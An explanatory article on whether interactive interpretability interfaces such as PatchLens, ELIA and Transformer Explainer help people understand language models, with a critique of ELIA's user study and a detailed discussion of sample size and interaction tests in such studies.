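# Do interpretability interfaces help people understand language models? User studies and how to run them

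## What do these interfaces show, and what counts as understanding a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its users see the prompt they typed and the reply that came back. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the long calculation between the two does. In recent years researchers have built interactive tools, called interpretability interfaces, that display model internals (the intermediate quantities a model computes between input and output, and the components that compute them) or analyses of them. Many let the user change something and watch the result, and some are made for people with no training in AI. The tools are meant to help people understand the model better. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by understanding.

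### From a prompt to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for non-experts, uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" as a running example. A model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text it works on. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um", so the seven-word prompt is at least ten tokens long.

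The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Attention, a mechanism inside each layer, carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "um" can depend on "The" but not on "city". The larger Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so this one short prompt produces well over a thousand activations, which nobody can read in their raw form.

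After the last layer, the model converts the activation at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. At the final token, "of", the most probable next token is "Rome". The model also predicts what follows each earlier token, such as "The" and "Colosseum", but a chat window never shows these predictions. To get the word after "Rome", the software adds "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again.

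### Four displays

An attribution heatmap has input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other, and each cell's colour shows how much that input token influenced that output token. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) offers three ways to compute this influence. The easiest to picture is occlusion, which hides one input token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. In the paper's example prompt, "The capital of France is", "France" gets the highest score. For the Colosseum prompt, the cells linking the pieces of "Colosseum" to "Rome" would probably have the strongest colour. The heatmap would then show which words mattered, but not what happened to them in the layers between input and output.

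The logit lens fills in some of that gap by applying the model's final conversion step to activations from earlier layers. If h is an activation and W is the matrix that turns activations into vocabulary scores, the model's real prediction is softmax(Wh) with h from the last layer, leaving aside a rescaling step. Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens computes the same expression with h from layer 5, or 20, or 40. PatchLens displays the results in a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. Each cell shows the most probable word, with darker shading for higher probability. Clicking the cell for "um" at layer 40 opens a list of the ten highest-ranked tokens, which includes "Rome" even though the words "is in the city of" come later. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the lens approximates what information is present at a layer, that later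 layers may overwrite this information, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. The presence of "Rome" in the list therefore doesn't establish that the model "knows" the answer by layer 40.

Testing whether the model uses the information the lens shows requires changing the model's activations. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one respect. Here, one begins with the Eiffel Tower and the other is the earlier Colosseum prompt, with the same words after the landmark. The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second and, partway through, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid to the other. The layer-20 cell at "Tower" lists "France" first and "Paris" third. Dragging it onto "um" at the same layer of the Colosseum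 prompt changes the final answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch only detects what differs between the two prompts. Swapping one landmark for another finds where the model handles the landmark, while swapping "city of" for "country of" finds where it settles which fact about the landmark to recall. Both patches miss whatever treats the two prompts alike, such as the machinery for English grammar. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run that gives the desired answer into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient for that answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. In a model with backup components, an activation can be sufficient without being necessary. Successfully dragging one activation from one prompt to the other therefore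 supports a claim about only that location in that pair of prompts, so researchers repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompts before making broader claims.

A circuit graph is the most ambitious of the four displays and the furthest from the raw numbers. The version in ELIA depends on a second, smaller network, which Eidt and Feldhus trained to reproduce the model's activations from a limited set of features, which are recurring patterns that are active or inactive on a given input. Another AI model gives each feature a short label based on the tokens that activate it most. The user sees the features as dots arranged by layer, with larger dots for stronger activation and thicker lines for stronger influence. For the France prompt, early layers hold features for article usage and for countries, and late layers hold one labelled "Geographical knowledge". A graph for the Colosseum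 prompt might lead from a landmark feature through something to do with Italy to "Rome". When Eidt and Feldhus switched off the features and paths in their graphs, output probabilities changed much more than when they switched off random ones, which is some evidence that the graphs pick out parts that matter, but does not show that the labels are right.

All four displays need access to the model's internals, which in practice means they work only on open models. ELIA analyses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and PatchLens serves models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B. All of these models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

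### What "understanding" can mean

The table lists four different things someone might learn from an hour with such displays. It also includes self-rated understanding, which many studies measure instead of the other four.

| What the researcher tests | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | A logit lens cell in the row "Tower" shows "France". What does that mean? | The activation there comes closest to predicting "France". The model has not output it. |
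| Explaining how the model works | How does the model produce the word after "Rome"? | The software adds "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again. |
| Predicting what it will do | What word follows "The Colosseum is in Paris. The Colosseum is in the city of"? | Whatever this particular model outputs |
| Making a better decision with it | Two models both answer "Rome". Judging by their displays, which one should answer questions about other landmarks? | The one that makes fewer mistakes on those questions |
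| Self-rated understanding | Do you agree that you could explain why the model answered "Rome"? | None |

A prediction test measures understanding of the model only when general knowledge doesn't give away the answer. This is why the prediction question uses an odd-looking prompt. If asked what follows the original prompt, almost anyone will say "Rome" because they know where the Colosseum is, whether or not they understand the model.

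*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a conceptual article on explainable AI (XAI, the wider field of methods for making AI decisions intelligible), divides understanding more coarsely, into "knowing that", which it calls comprehension, and "knowing how" to do or decide something, which it calls enabledness. The first two rows of the table roughly correspond to comprehension and the next two to enabledness. The article describes the two as highly interdependent, each helping the other develop as an explanation proceeds. That may well be true over a long course of learning, but it doesn't justify testing one after a single session and reporting the other.

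Researchers have used all of these tests. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists studies of whether users can simulate a model, catch its errors, make more accurate decisions or rely on it to the right degree. It separately lists studies of whether people understand the explanation itself, which consistently found that people's readings differed from the intended one. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) provides an example of a decision test. Participants saw three image classifiers that made identical decisions on five pictures, and had to pick the one that would be most accurate on new data. Only the classifiers' explanations differed, so participants had to base their choice on those.

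Success on one test is weak evidence of success on another. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line charts in which a highlight marked the stretch that an AI had supposedly used to sort each chart into class A or class B. There was no AI, and the researchers had built the charts so that a peak in one place meant A and a valley meant B, which gave them a known rule for scoring. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without it, described the rule in their own words and rated the explanations. In the group whose highlights were fully accurate, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 named the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. In a second group, whose highlights overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 17 people named the rule,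 but nine of those 17 got fewer than 16 predictions right.

Self-ratings were even less accurate. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights (70% and 55% overlap), participants predicted 54.4% and 52.5% of the charts correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with accurate highlights. The comparisons with self-ratings and written rules were exploratory. A bump in a curve is also hard to describe, so some of the nine who named a wrong rule may have understood more than they could put into words. The task was also very different from studying a language model. But the measures gave different results even though the researchers knew the rule for certain, which they usually don't in a study of a real model.

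*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. Among 128 participants, adding AI-written explanations to charts raised perceived understanding by 0.352 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43). The effect is clear, but participants' actual understanding may or may not have improved.

### How a study compares people

Claims about what helps people understand models often come before any test. In *Interpretative Interfaces*, Benabdallah (2026) argues that explanation alone does not produce understanding, and that people learn more by handling a system's inner workings directly, much as readers made books their own by writing in the margins. The argument draws on literary theory and book history. The proposed interface was still in an exploratory design phase, with user workshops planned.

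To test this, a researcher could let some participants drag activations around and give the others a written explanation of the same material. Each group is called an arm of the study. Random assignment means that chance decides who goes in which arm. This prevents keener or better-informed people from choosing the same arm, though in a small study they may still end up together by chance.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Lincroft and colleagues chose this design to compare PatchLens with another teaching tool, because whatever a person learned from the first tool would carry over to the second. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees all the conditions, as the 18 students who tried ELIA's three analysis pages did. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison, but it allows carry-over between conditions.

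Testing participants before and after they use an interface measures how much each one learned, but the first test may also alert them to what to look for. The PatchLens study tested participants only after use, which avoids this problem and saves time. With random assignment, this design still allows a fair comparison between groups, but it doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

### How often anyone checks

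Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database with the help of a librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A second search, for phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview", cut these to 253, which the team read and scored by hand. Sixteen were off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had tested their method on people, and 128 out of 18,254 is 0.7%. (A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126; the paper itself has 128.)

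The widely cited figure of 0.7% is a minimum. The team did not open the other 18,001 papers, but counted them as untested because their titles and abstracts lacked certain phrases. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentions "a user study" and uses none of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues consider the possibility that they are wrong by a factor of ten, which would give 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated its method with users. The true share is probably closer to one in five, which is still low for a field that aims to provide explanations.

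The quality of the 128 tests is also a concern. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part. According to Suh and colleagues, many of them asked participants little more than whether the method was explainable, yes or no, which is a minimal measure of self-rated understanding.

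## Can an interface bring novices level with experienced users?

Most people who might want to know why a language model gave an answer have no training in AI, so an interface that helps only those who already know how such models work is of little use to them. Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA, their web application for a broad audience, by giving participants questions with fixed correct answers and checking whether scores depended on what participants had known about language models, or done with them, before the study. They found no clear dependence and concluded that ELIA had helped to close the gap between novices and experienced users. That may be true, but the study could have produced the same scores even if ELIA had not changed the gap.

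### Eighteen students and three pages

ELIA has three analysis pages. One shows the attribution heatmap, and another shows the circuit graph, with a Subnetwork Explorer that isolates the pathways into and out of a single feature. The third uses function vectors to place a prompt among the kinds of task a model can do. To build it, Eidt and Feldhus collected five example prompts for each of 120 task categories, such as naming a country's capital or detecting spam, and averaged the model's last-layer activations at the final token within each category. When a user types a new prompt, ELIA computes the same activation for it and finds the category averages that point in the most similar direction. It then shows the prompt among the categories in a three-dimensional plot, using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the activations to the few directions along which they differ most.

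On each page, a second AI model, which can read both images and text, explains the display in plain language. ELIA automatically checks these explanations against the data behind the display. Eidt and Feldhus credit the explanations in particular with helping novices.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates worked through all three pages with a facilitator present. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each page, rated the pages and discussed them in interviews. The average comprehension score (the share of questions answered correctly) was 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for intermediates and 1.00 for students classed as experts. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation was not statistically significant by the conventional 5% cutoff. Its p-value was 0.23, meaning that if there were no relationship, a correlation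 at least this far from zero would still occur in about 23% of studies of this size.

In the interviews, the students sounded less at ease with the tool than their scores suggest. They called the PCA plot and the Subnetwork Explorer "very clear", but found heatmaps confusing and were often overwhelmed by how much the main circuit graph showed at once. They often relied on the facilitator for context. Several of their suggestions, such as summaries, tooltips and detail that adapts to the user, would have built some of that help into the tool.

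The paper's abstract exists in two versions. In the ACL Anthology, the conference organiser's archive, Eidt and Feldhus write that the AI-written explanations "successfully bridged the knowledge gap for non-experts" and that the system "effectively leveled the playing field". In the preprint and the Fraunhofer research organisation's record, they write that the explanations "helped bridge" the gap and that the result suggests the system "reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels". The milder wording is better, but it rests on the same non-significant correlation. In both versions, Eidt and Feldhus also say the gap narrowed, although nobody had measured it beforehand.

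### A test with no room at the top

The 18 students answered nine questions each, for a total of 162 answers. Novices averaged 0.95, and intermediates and experts did better, so the whole group gave at most about eight wrong answers. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to the maximum that a test cannot show differences between people or conditions. Two students who both get nine out of nine may understand very different amounts, so the small gap between novices and experts is not evidence that the interface brought novices level.

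The interviews also suggest that the questions were easy. Students who found heatmaps confusing and the circuit graph overwhelming still got almost everything right. Perhaps they worked out the answers from general knowledge or the wording of the options, or found them in the AI-written text without reading the display. The facilitator may have helped too. If novices asked for more help than the others did, the facilitator helped close the gap between them, and people using ELIA on their own would not have that help.

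The correlation is very imprecise. The usual confidence interval for a correlation r from n people uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The standard error of z (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.30 and n = 18, z is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.26. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.67. That range runs from experienced students doing slightly worse than novices to experience accounting for about 45% of the variation in scores (0.67 squared), which would be a large gap. The limits are approximate because the calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, and these were bunched at the maximum. Bunching also tends to pull a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship between experience and understanding may well be stronger than 0.30.

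The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true correlation that a study of a given size would find significant 80% of the time. It corresponds to a true z about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which for 18 people means a correlation of about 0.6. If the true correlation were the 0.30 that Eidt and Feldhus observed, a study of 18 people would reach significance only about 22% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 85 people.

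Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a treatment works equally well for everyone. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study on how to judge such analyses, states that a non-significant result from a test with low power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size) is not strong evidence that groups respond alike. A claim of no important difference requires a test with a high probability of detecting the smallest difference that matters. Researchers should set that difference in advance and should not calculate power from the effect they observed. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the danger of underpowered tests as a "false sense of consistency", which fits the ELIA result well.

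A bigger sample and harder questions would not fix two problems with the study's design. Participants took no test before using ELIA, so nobody knows how far apart the novices and experts were at the start. They were also all studying computer science, and a novice on such a course may already know a good deal about how software processes text, so the gap may have been small from the beginning.

Another limitation is that all 18 students used ELIA with both its displays and its AI-written explanations. With a group that didn't use ELIA, Eidt and Feldhus could have found out whether novices lag behind without it. To credit the explanations specifically, they would also have needed a group with only the displays, since the displays, the explanations and the facilitator could each have produced the high scores. In their limitations section, they describe the study as limited to subjective ratings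 and short-term use, which is much more modest than either abstract.

### Did the students prefer interactive displays?

Eidt and Feldhus also report a clear preference for interactive, explorable interfaces over simpler, static ones. The natural test is to compare interactive and static versions of the same display, but ELIA offered no static version. The students compared three different analyses, which differ in what they reveal about the model, how much they put on the screen and how familiar the picture looks. The function vector plot resembles a map, with similar tasks close together. Eidt and Feldhus link the students' preference to "strong conceptual metaphors" as well as to interactivity, so a static version of the plot might have been nearly as popular.

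It is also unclear which displays count as static, because Eidt and Feldhus call the attribution heatmap interactive in one part of the paper and put heatmaps among the static visuals in another. If the heatmap is interactive, one of the interactive displays was among the least liked. The circuit page also complicates the claim, because it contained both the much-praised Subnetwork Explorer and the graph that overwhelmed people. The explorer shows a small part of the graph at a time, so students may have liked it because they saw less at once.

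The statistical comparison of the page ratings also has a problem. Eidt and Feldhus used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test assumes that different people supplied each group's ratings, but the same 18 students rated every page. Suppose half of them are generous and rate the three pages 5, 6 and 7, while the other half are strict and rate them 1, 2 and 3. All 18 agree on the order, but in the pooled ranking the strict students' favourite page falls below the generous students' least favourite, which partly obscures the agreement. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the pages separately for each person. With ratings like these, using the wrong test is more likely to hide a real difference between pages than to produce a false one, so this is a smaller problem than the missing static version.

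### Measuring what people already know

A better study of whether an interface brings novices level with experienced users needs a good measure of prior experience. Researchers can ask whether someone has taken a machine learning course, written code that calls a model, or looked at a model's internals. Questions about specific activities like these are harder to misread than a general one such as "How experienced are you with language models?" The general question is the easiest to ask, but someone who chats with a model every day and someone who has trained a small one may both answer "very".

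Even an accurate history of activities does not show what a person knows, and people can misjudge their own understanding, as they did in the chart experiment by Baer and colleagues. It therefore makes sense to add a short knowledge test to the self-report. The test could include the earlier question about how a model produces the word after "Rome" and some questions that only a specialist would get right, because a test of prior knowledge can have a ceiling too. If self-described experts score no better than self-described novices, the researcher learns before the main analysis that the labels mean little.

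Participants should take this test before they see the interface and before the researcher assigns them to arms, because the interface might change what the test measures. Its questions should differ from those in the final test, and a gap of a few days between the two would help keep the first test from preparing participants for the second. If the test is short and noisy and the analysis uses experience as a numerical score, random error in that score makes the relationship between experience and comprehension look weaker than it is. With a reliability of 0.6 (meaning 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people), the estimated relationship shrinks to about 60% of its true size. Any change in that relationship shrinks in the same proportion, so an unreliable test can hide real levelling.

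Researchers can use a measure of experience to screen participants, for instance by turning away anyone who has taken a machine learning course. This gives clearer results about novices, but without experienced users in the study, researchers can't test whether the interface narrows the gap between the two groups.

Researchers can stratify, which means grouping participants by prior knowledge and then randomising within each group. Suppose 20 of 80 participants are experienced. If the researchers assign people to two equal arms purely by chance, one arm will get at least 14 of the 20 about 7% of the time. Stratifying puts ten experienced participants in each arm.

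Researchers can also adjust for experience in the analysis by including it as a covariate (a variable measured beforehand that helps to predict the outcome). This compares people with and without the tool who have the same prior knowledge. It also makes the study more precise. If the knowledge test has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, it accounts for a quarter of the variation between people, and the study needs roughly a quarter fewer participants to detect the same difference between groups. Researchers should choose the covariate before seeing the results, since trying several and keeping the one that gives the most favorable result makes false positives more likely. This form of adjustment estimates only the tool's average effect, so it doesn't show whether novices gained more than anyone else.

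### What levelling means in an equation

To say that a tool levels is to say that the gap between novices and experienced users is smaller with the tool than without it. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one thing (the tool) depends on the value of another (experience). The simplest model that contains one is

score = b0 + b1(tool) + b2(experience) + b3(tool × experience)

Here "tool" is 1 for people who use the interface and 0 for those who do not, and "experience" is 1 for experienced people and 0 for novices. b0 is the novices' average score without the tool, b1 is how much the tool adds for novices, and b2 is the gap between the two groups without the tool. b3 is how much that gap changes when people have the tool, and it is negative if the tool narrows the gap.

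The table gives average scores from two invented studies, in percentage points. Each has equal numbers of novices and experienced participants.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test: novices | 50 | 72.5 | +22.5 |
| Hard test: experienced | 75 | 82.5 | +7.5 |
| Hard test: gap | 25 | 10 | −15 |
| Easy test: novices | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Easy test: experienced | 100 | 100 | 0 |
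| Easy test: gap | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With the hard test, the tool cuts the gap from 25 points to 10, so b3 is −15. With the easy test, the tool has no effect on anyone, so b3 is zero. A researcher who saw only the "with the tool" column would find a larger gap on the hard test (10 points) than on the easy one (5 points), even though the tool narrowed the gap only on the hard test. ELIA has data only for that column, and its scores of 0.95 for novices and 1.00 for experts match those on the easy test.

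A control group without the tool removes this problem, but a test's maximum score can still make the results misleading. If a tool would add 20 points to everyone's score, novices who start at 60 would rise to 80, but experienced users who start at 90 could only reach the maximum of 100. The measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 20 even though the tool helped both groups equally. Researchers can guard against this by trying the questions on experienced people beforehand and replacing any that nearly everyone gets right.

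Whether a tool appears to bring novices closer to experienced users can depend on the scale. Suppose it raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 70% among novices and from 80% to 90% among experienced users. In percentage points, novices gained twice as much. In odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), novices went from 1 to about 2.3 and experienced users from 4 to 9, so both groups slightly more than doubled their odds and there was hardly any levelling. Both descriptions are correct. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, which deals with outcomes that have two possible values, recommends choosing the measure before analysing the data, because the estimated difference in effect between groups can vary greatly with the measure. Percentage points are probably the more natural choice for comprehension scores, since readers will take "the gap" to mean a difference in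 scores.

Whatever the scale, the analysis has to test the difference between the two groups' gains directly (an interaction test). Suppose novices gain 12 points from a tool and experienced users gain 8, each with a standard error of 5. The first gain is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.11), but this doesn't show that the tool helps novices more. The gains differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many published interaction studies appear to have worked. The medical *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* also says that definitive claims that groups differ always need an interaction test. It adds that in fields such as rare diseases, where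 large samples aren't feasible, authors may reasonably point out a possible difference without one.

Research on chatbots at work has properly tested whether a tool narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it, while the other half signed up for a text editor so that both groups had a similar interruption. Evaluators graded the texts without knowing which group they came from, and the researchers used the grade on the first task to measure prior ability.

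In the arm without ChatGPT, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored about 0.49 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, they scored 0.25 points higher. The difference between the two slopes, −0.24 (95% interval −0.41 to −0.08), corresponds to b3 in the equation and is clear evidence of levelling. The correlations between first and second grades were also 0.49 and 0.25. ELIA's correlation of 0.30 falls between them. Its exact position means little because the two studies measured different things, but it illustrates how little we can learn from a single correlation without a comparison arm. The comparison also accounts for luck, because some people who do badly on the first task had an off day and will improve on the second without help, and this happens equally in both arms.

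In that experiment, ChatGPT evened out the quality of the finished text. According to Noy and Zhang, 68% of the people in the ChatGPT arm reported submitting its first output without editing it. Many weaker writers therefore matched stronger ones by handing in much the same machine-written prose. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. People with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, a gap about three-quarters smaller. When the participants then did a follow-up exercise without the assistant, the education gaps were still there.

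A novice who can look up the answer in an AI-written explanation may score as well as an expert while the explanation is on the screen, and much worse once it is gone. That may not matter to an employer who only wants a good report, but it matters a great deal for a tool whose purpose is understanding. A study of whether an interpretability interface brings novices level with experts should therefore include some questions that participants answer with the tool closed, preferably about prompts they have not yet seen.

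### What the interaction costs in participants

Interactions are expensive to measure. The statistician Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the cost from two standard errors. Take N people, half of them with the tool and half without, with novices making up half of each arm. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores within each group. The tool's average effect, called the main effect, is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is

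√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference between two differences. It involves four averages, each based on only N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power.

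The invented hard test has these proportions. Novices gained 22.5 points and experienced users 7.5, so the average effect was 15 points and the gap also shrank by 15. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 56 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 223 for the same chance of detecting the change in the gap. With 18 participants, split as evenly as possible, the gap would have to change by about 53 points for an 80% chance of detecting the change, but it was only 25 points to begin with.

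The meaning of b1 depends on how the variables are coded. When they take the values 0 and 1, as in the equation above, b1 is the gain for novices, 22.5 points. Reading it as the tool's average effect, which is 15 points, would overstate that effect by half. Coding both variables as −0.5 and 0.5 makes b1 the average effect, as long as the groups are equal in size.

The figure of 16 in Gelman's title comes from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which he considers a reasonable starting point when a treatment works in much the same way for everybody. Halving the interaction quadruples the required sample again, to about 890 people in this example. At the other extreme, a tool that helped novices a lot and experts not at all would have an interaction twice the size of its main effect, and detecting it would need no more participants than detecting the main effect.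 Designers of novice-friendly tools may hope for something close to that, but if they plan their studies around it, they should say so in advance.

A study that is too small can miss a real interaction, and it tends to exaggerate any interaction it detects. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. In the 10% of studies that reach significance, the estimated interaction is on average more than three times its true size. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the literature will greatly overstate how much these tools narrow the gap between novices and experienced users.

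Data Colada gets a similar number using a different method. If 100 people were enough to find an effect in one group, showing that the effect is 70% smaller in another group takes about 800. The invented tool is close to this case, since its effect is 67% smaller for experienced users (7.5 points) than for novices (22.5 points).

All these figures assume groups of equal size, which here means as many experienced participants as novices. People who know how language models work are scarce, so an open call for volunteers will usually produce far fewer of them than novices. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) worked out the consequences of unequal groups for clinical trials in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*. If a share p of participants belongs to one group, the variance of the estimated interaction (its standard error squared) is 4σ²/(p(1 −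 p)N), which is smallest when p is one half. With 20% experienced participants, a study needs about 1.6 times as many people as a balanced one, so the 223 participants in the example become about 350. With 10%, it needs about 2.8 times as many, or about 620.

A wrong guess about the share of experienced participants can also leave a study underpowered. Suppose a researcher expects 20% and chooses a sample size that gives 80% power, but only 5% of participants are experienced. By the same formula, power drops to about 33%. Reichmann and colleagues compared several remedies in simulations. The simplest was quota sampling, in which the researcher fixes the number of people in each group beforehand and stops admitting people to a group once it is full. This kept power at 80% and false positives at 5%. Enlarging the sample after an interim look at the data also helped, but it did not always restore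 power to 80%.

Quotas may force the researcher to turn away willing novices while waiting for experts. They also make the sample less like the general public, so the tool's average effect in the study may differ from its effect on ordinary users. These drawbacks are usually acceptable in a study of whether a tool brings novices level with experts, because the average effect is not the main question and the researcher can still report the novices' gain separately.

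Many teams that build interpretability tools will not be able to recruit 223 people, let alone 620. They can still run the comparison and report the change in the gap with its margin of error. With 80 participants, half of them experienced, and the same spread of scores, a team might find that the gap shrank by 12 points, give or take 18.

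## Do interactive tools teach more than articles and videos?

People can already learn about language models from good articles and videos, so an interactive tool that takes a year to build should teach more than those do. Two randomized experiments, both much larger than the ELIA study, tested whether interactive tools teach more. In one, people who used an interactive tool did better on a quiz than people who read a blog post or watched a video. In the other, people who used interactive tutorials scored about the same as people who read the explanations in a PDF.

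### GPT-2 in a browser

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a free web page that teaches non-experts how a transformer, the neural network design behind today's main language models, works. The page downloads GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and runs it on the user's computer. The user types text and clicks a button, and an animation shows the numbers for each token as coloured bands moving from left to right through a layer. A list at the far right shows possible next tokens with their probabilities.

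Users can click on a part of the diagram to see the arithmetic behind it. In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into weights. The token then receives a weighted sum of those tokens' values. Each layer runs several copies of this mechanism, called heads, in parallel. The page shows one head in one layer at a time, and users can switch to the others.

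Users can also change how the model picks its next token. The temperature slider sets a number T by which the model divides every vocabulary score before applying softmax, so the probability of token i is

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where s is a score and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. A low T widens the gaps between scores and favours the top candidate, while a high T evens them out. In one of the paper's examples, the word "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one. Cho and colleagues hope that trying this out will correct the popular idea of temperature as a creativity control.

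More than 563,000 people had used the tool by the spring of 2026, according to *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*, a news item from Georgia Tech, where most of the team works. That shows many people are interested in such explanations, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

Gao, Shao and colleagues had earlier built *TransforLearn*, an interactive tutorial based on machine translation, the task for which Google introduced the transformer in 2017. They interviewed two lecturers and surveyed 25 students before designing it for beginners who already know some deep learning. They report that users generally did better on transformer-related tasks after using it. But people would probably improve after an hour with any decent material, so this result doesn't show that the tutorial teaches more than a video would.

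### First a preference, then a quiz

Cho and colleagues first compared their tool with a blog post in a within-subjects study of 145 people. Of these, 74% preferred the tool, and participants rated it higher on most usability questions, including enjoyment and willingness to use it again. The ratings for ease of use and ease of understanding could have been higher, and some people did not know what to look at first. The team therefore added a text card that guides the user through the model in 20 steps and highlights the relevant part of the screen at each one.

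If people prefer an interactive tool, that is a good reason to offer it, since they may stay with it longer. But their preference is weak evidence that they learn more from it. Participants who see a lively web page next to a static article can also easily guess which one the researchers made, and this may influence which one they say they prefer.

The main study was between-subjects and included a quiz. Cho and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Participants had to want to learn how text-generating AI works and to rate their familiarity with generative AI no higher than "Aware but don't understand", the third of five levels. Thirty per cent still had a background in computer science or information technology. After the team excluded people who failed checks on effort and attention, 90 remained, 30 in each arm.

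One group used Transformer Explainer, another read a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, and the third watched videos from 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel. The researchers cut anything unrelated to text generation so that each resource took about 30 minutes. Participants had up to 45 minutes, then put the material away and answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as why a model uses several attention heads and how temperature affects the text.

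People who used the tool got 73.3% of the questions right, or about five out of seven. They did significantly better than the blog and video arms (p = 0.021 for each). Both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for differences in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to 0.042, still below the usual 5% cutoff. The average score was also low enough to avoid the ceiling effect that spoiled the ELIA comparison.

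Cho and colleagues plot the scores of the other two arms in a chart and report no effect size, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. Before correction for the two comparisons, they correspond to differences of about 2.0 to 2.3 standard errors. With 30 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/30), or about 0.26, standard deviations. The tool's advantage was therefore about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, which on a quiz of this length probably means about one more correct answer. The 95% interval runs from almost nothing to about a full standard deviation. Effects detected in small studies tend to be overestimates, so the true advantage may well be smaller.

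### Which questions did the tool help with?

The quiz covered six learning objectives, chosen with three instructors, two of whom are co-authors of the paper. The tool's users did significantly better than the video group on the overall architecture (p = 0.026) and significantly better than the blog group on output probabilities, which include temperature (p = 0.011). On attention, which had two questions, they did better than both other groups, but the differences were not quite significant (p = 0.056 for both). The paper reports no significant advantage on the other three objectives: generating text one token at a time, turning text into numbers, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes tokens separately after attention.

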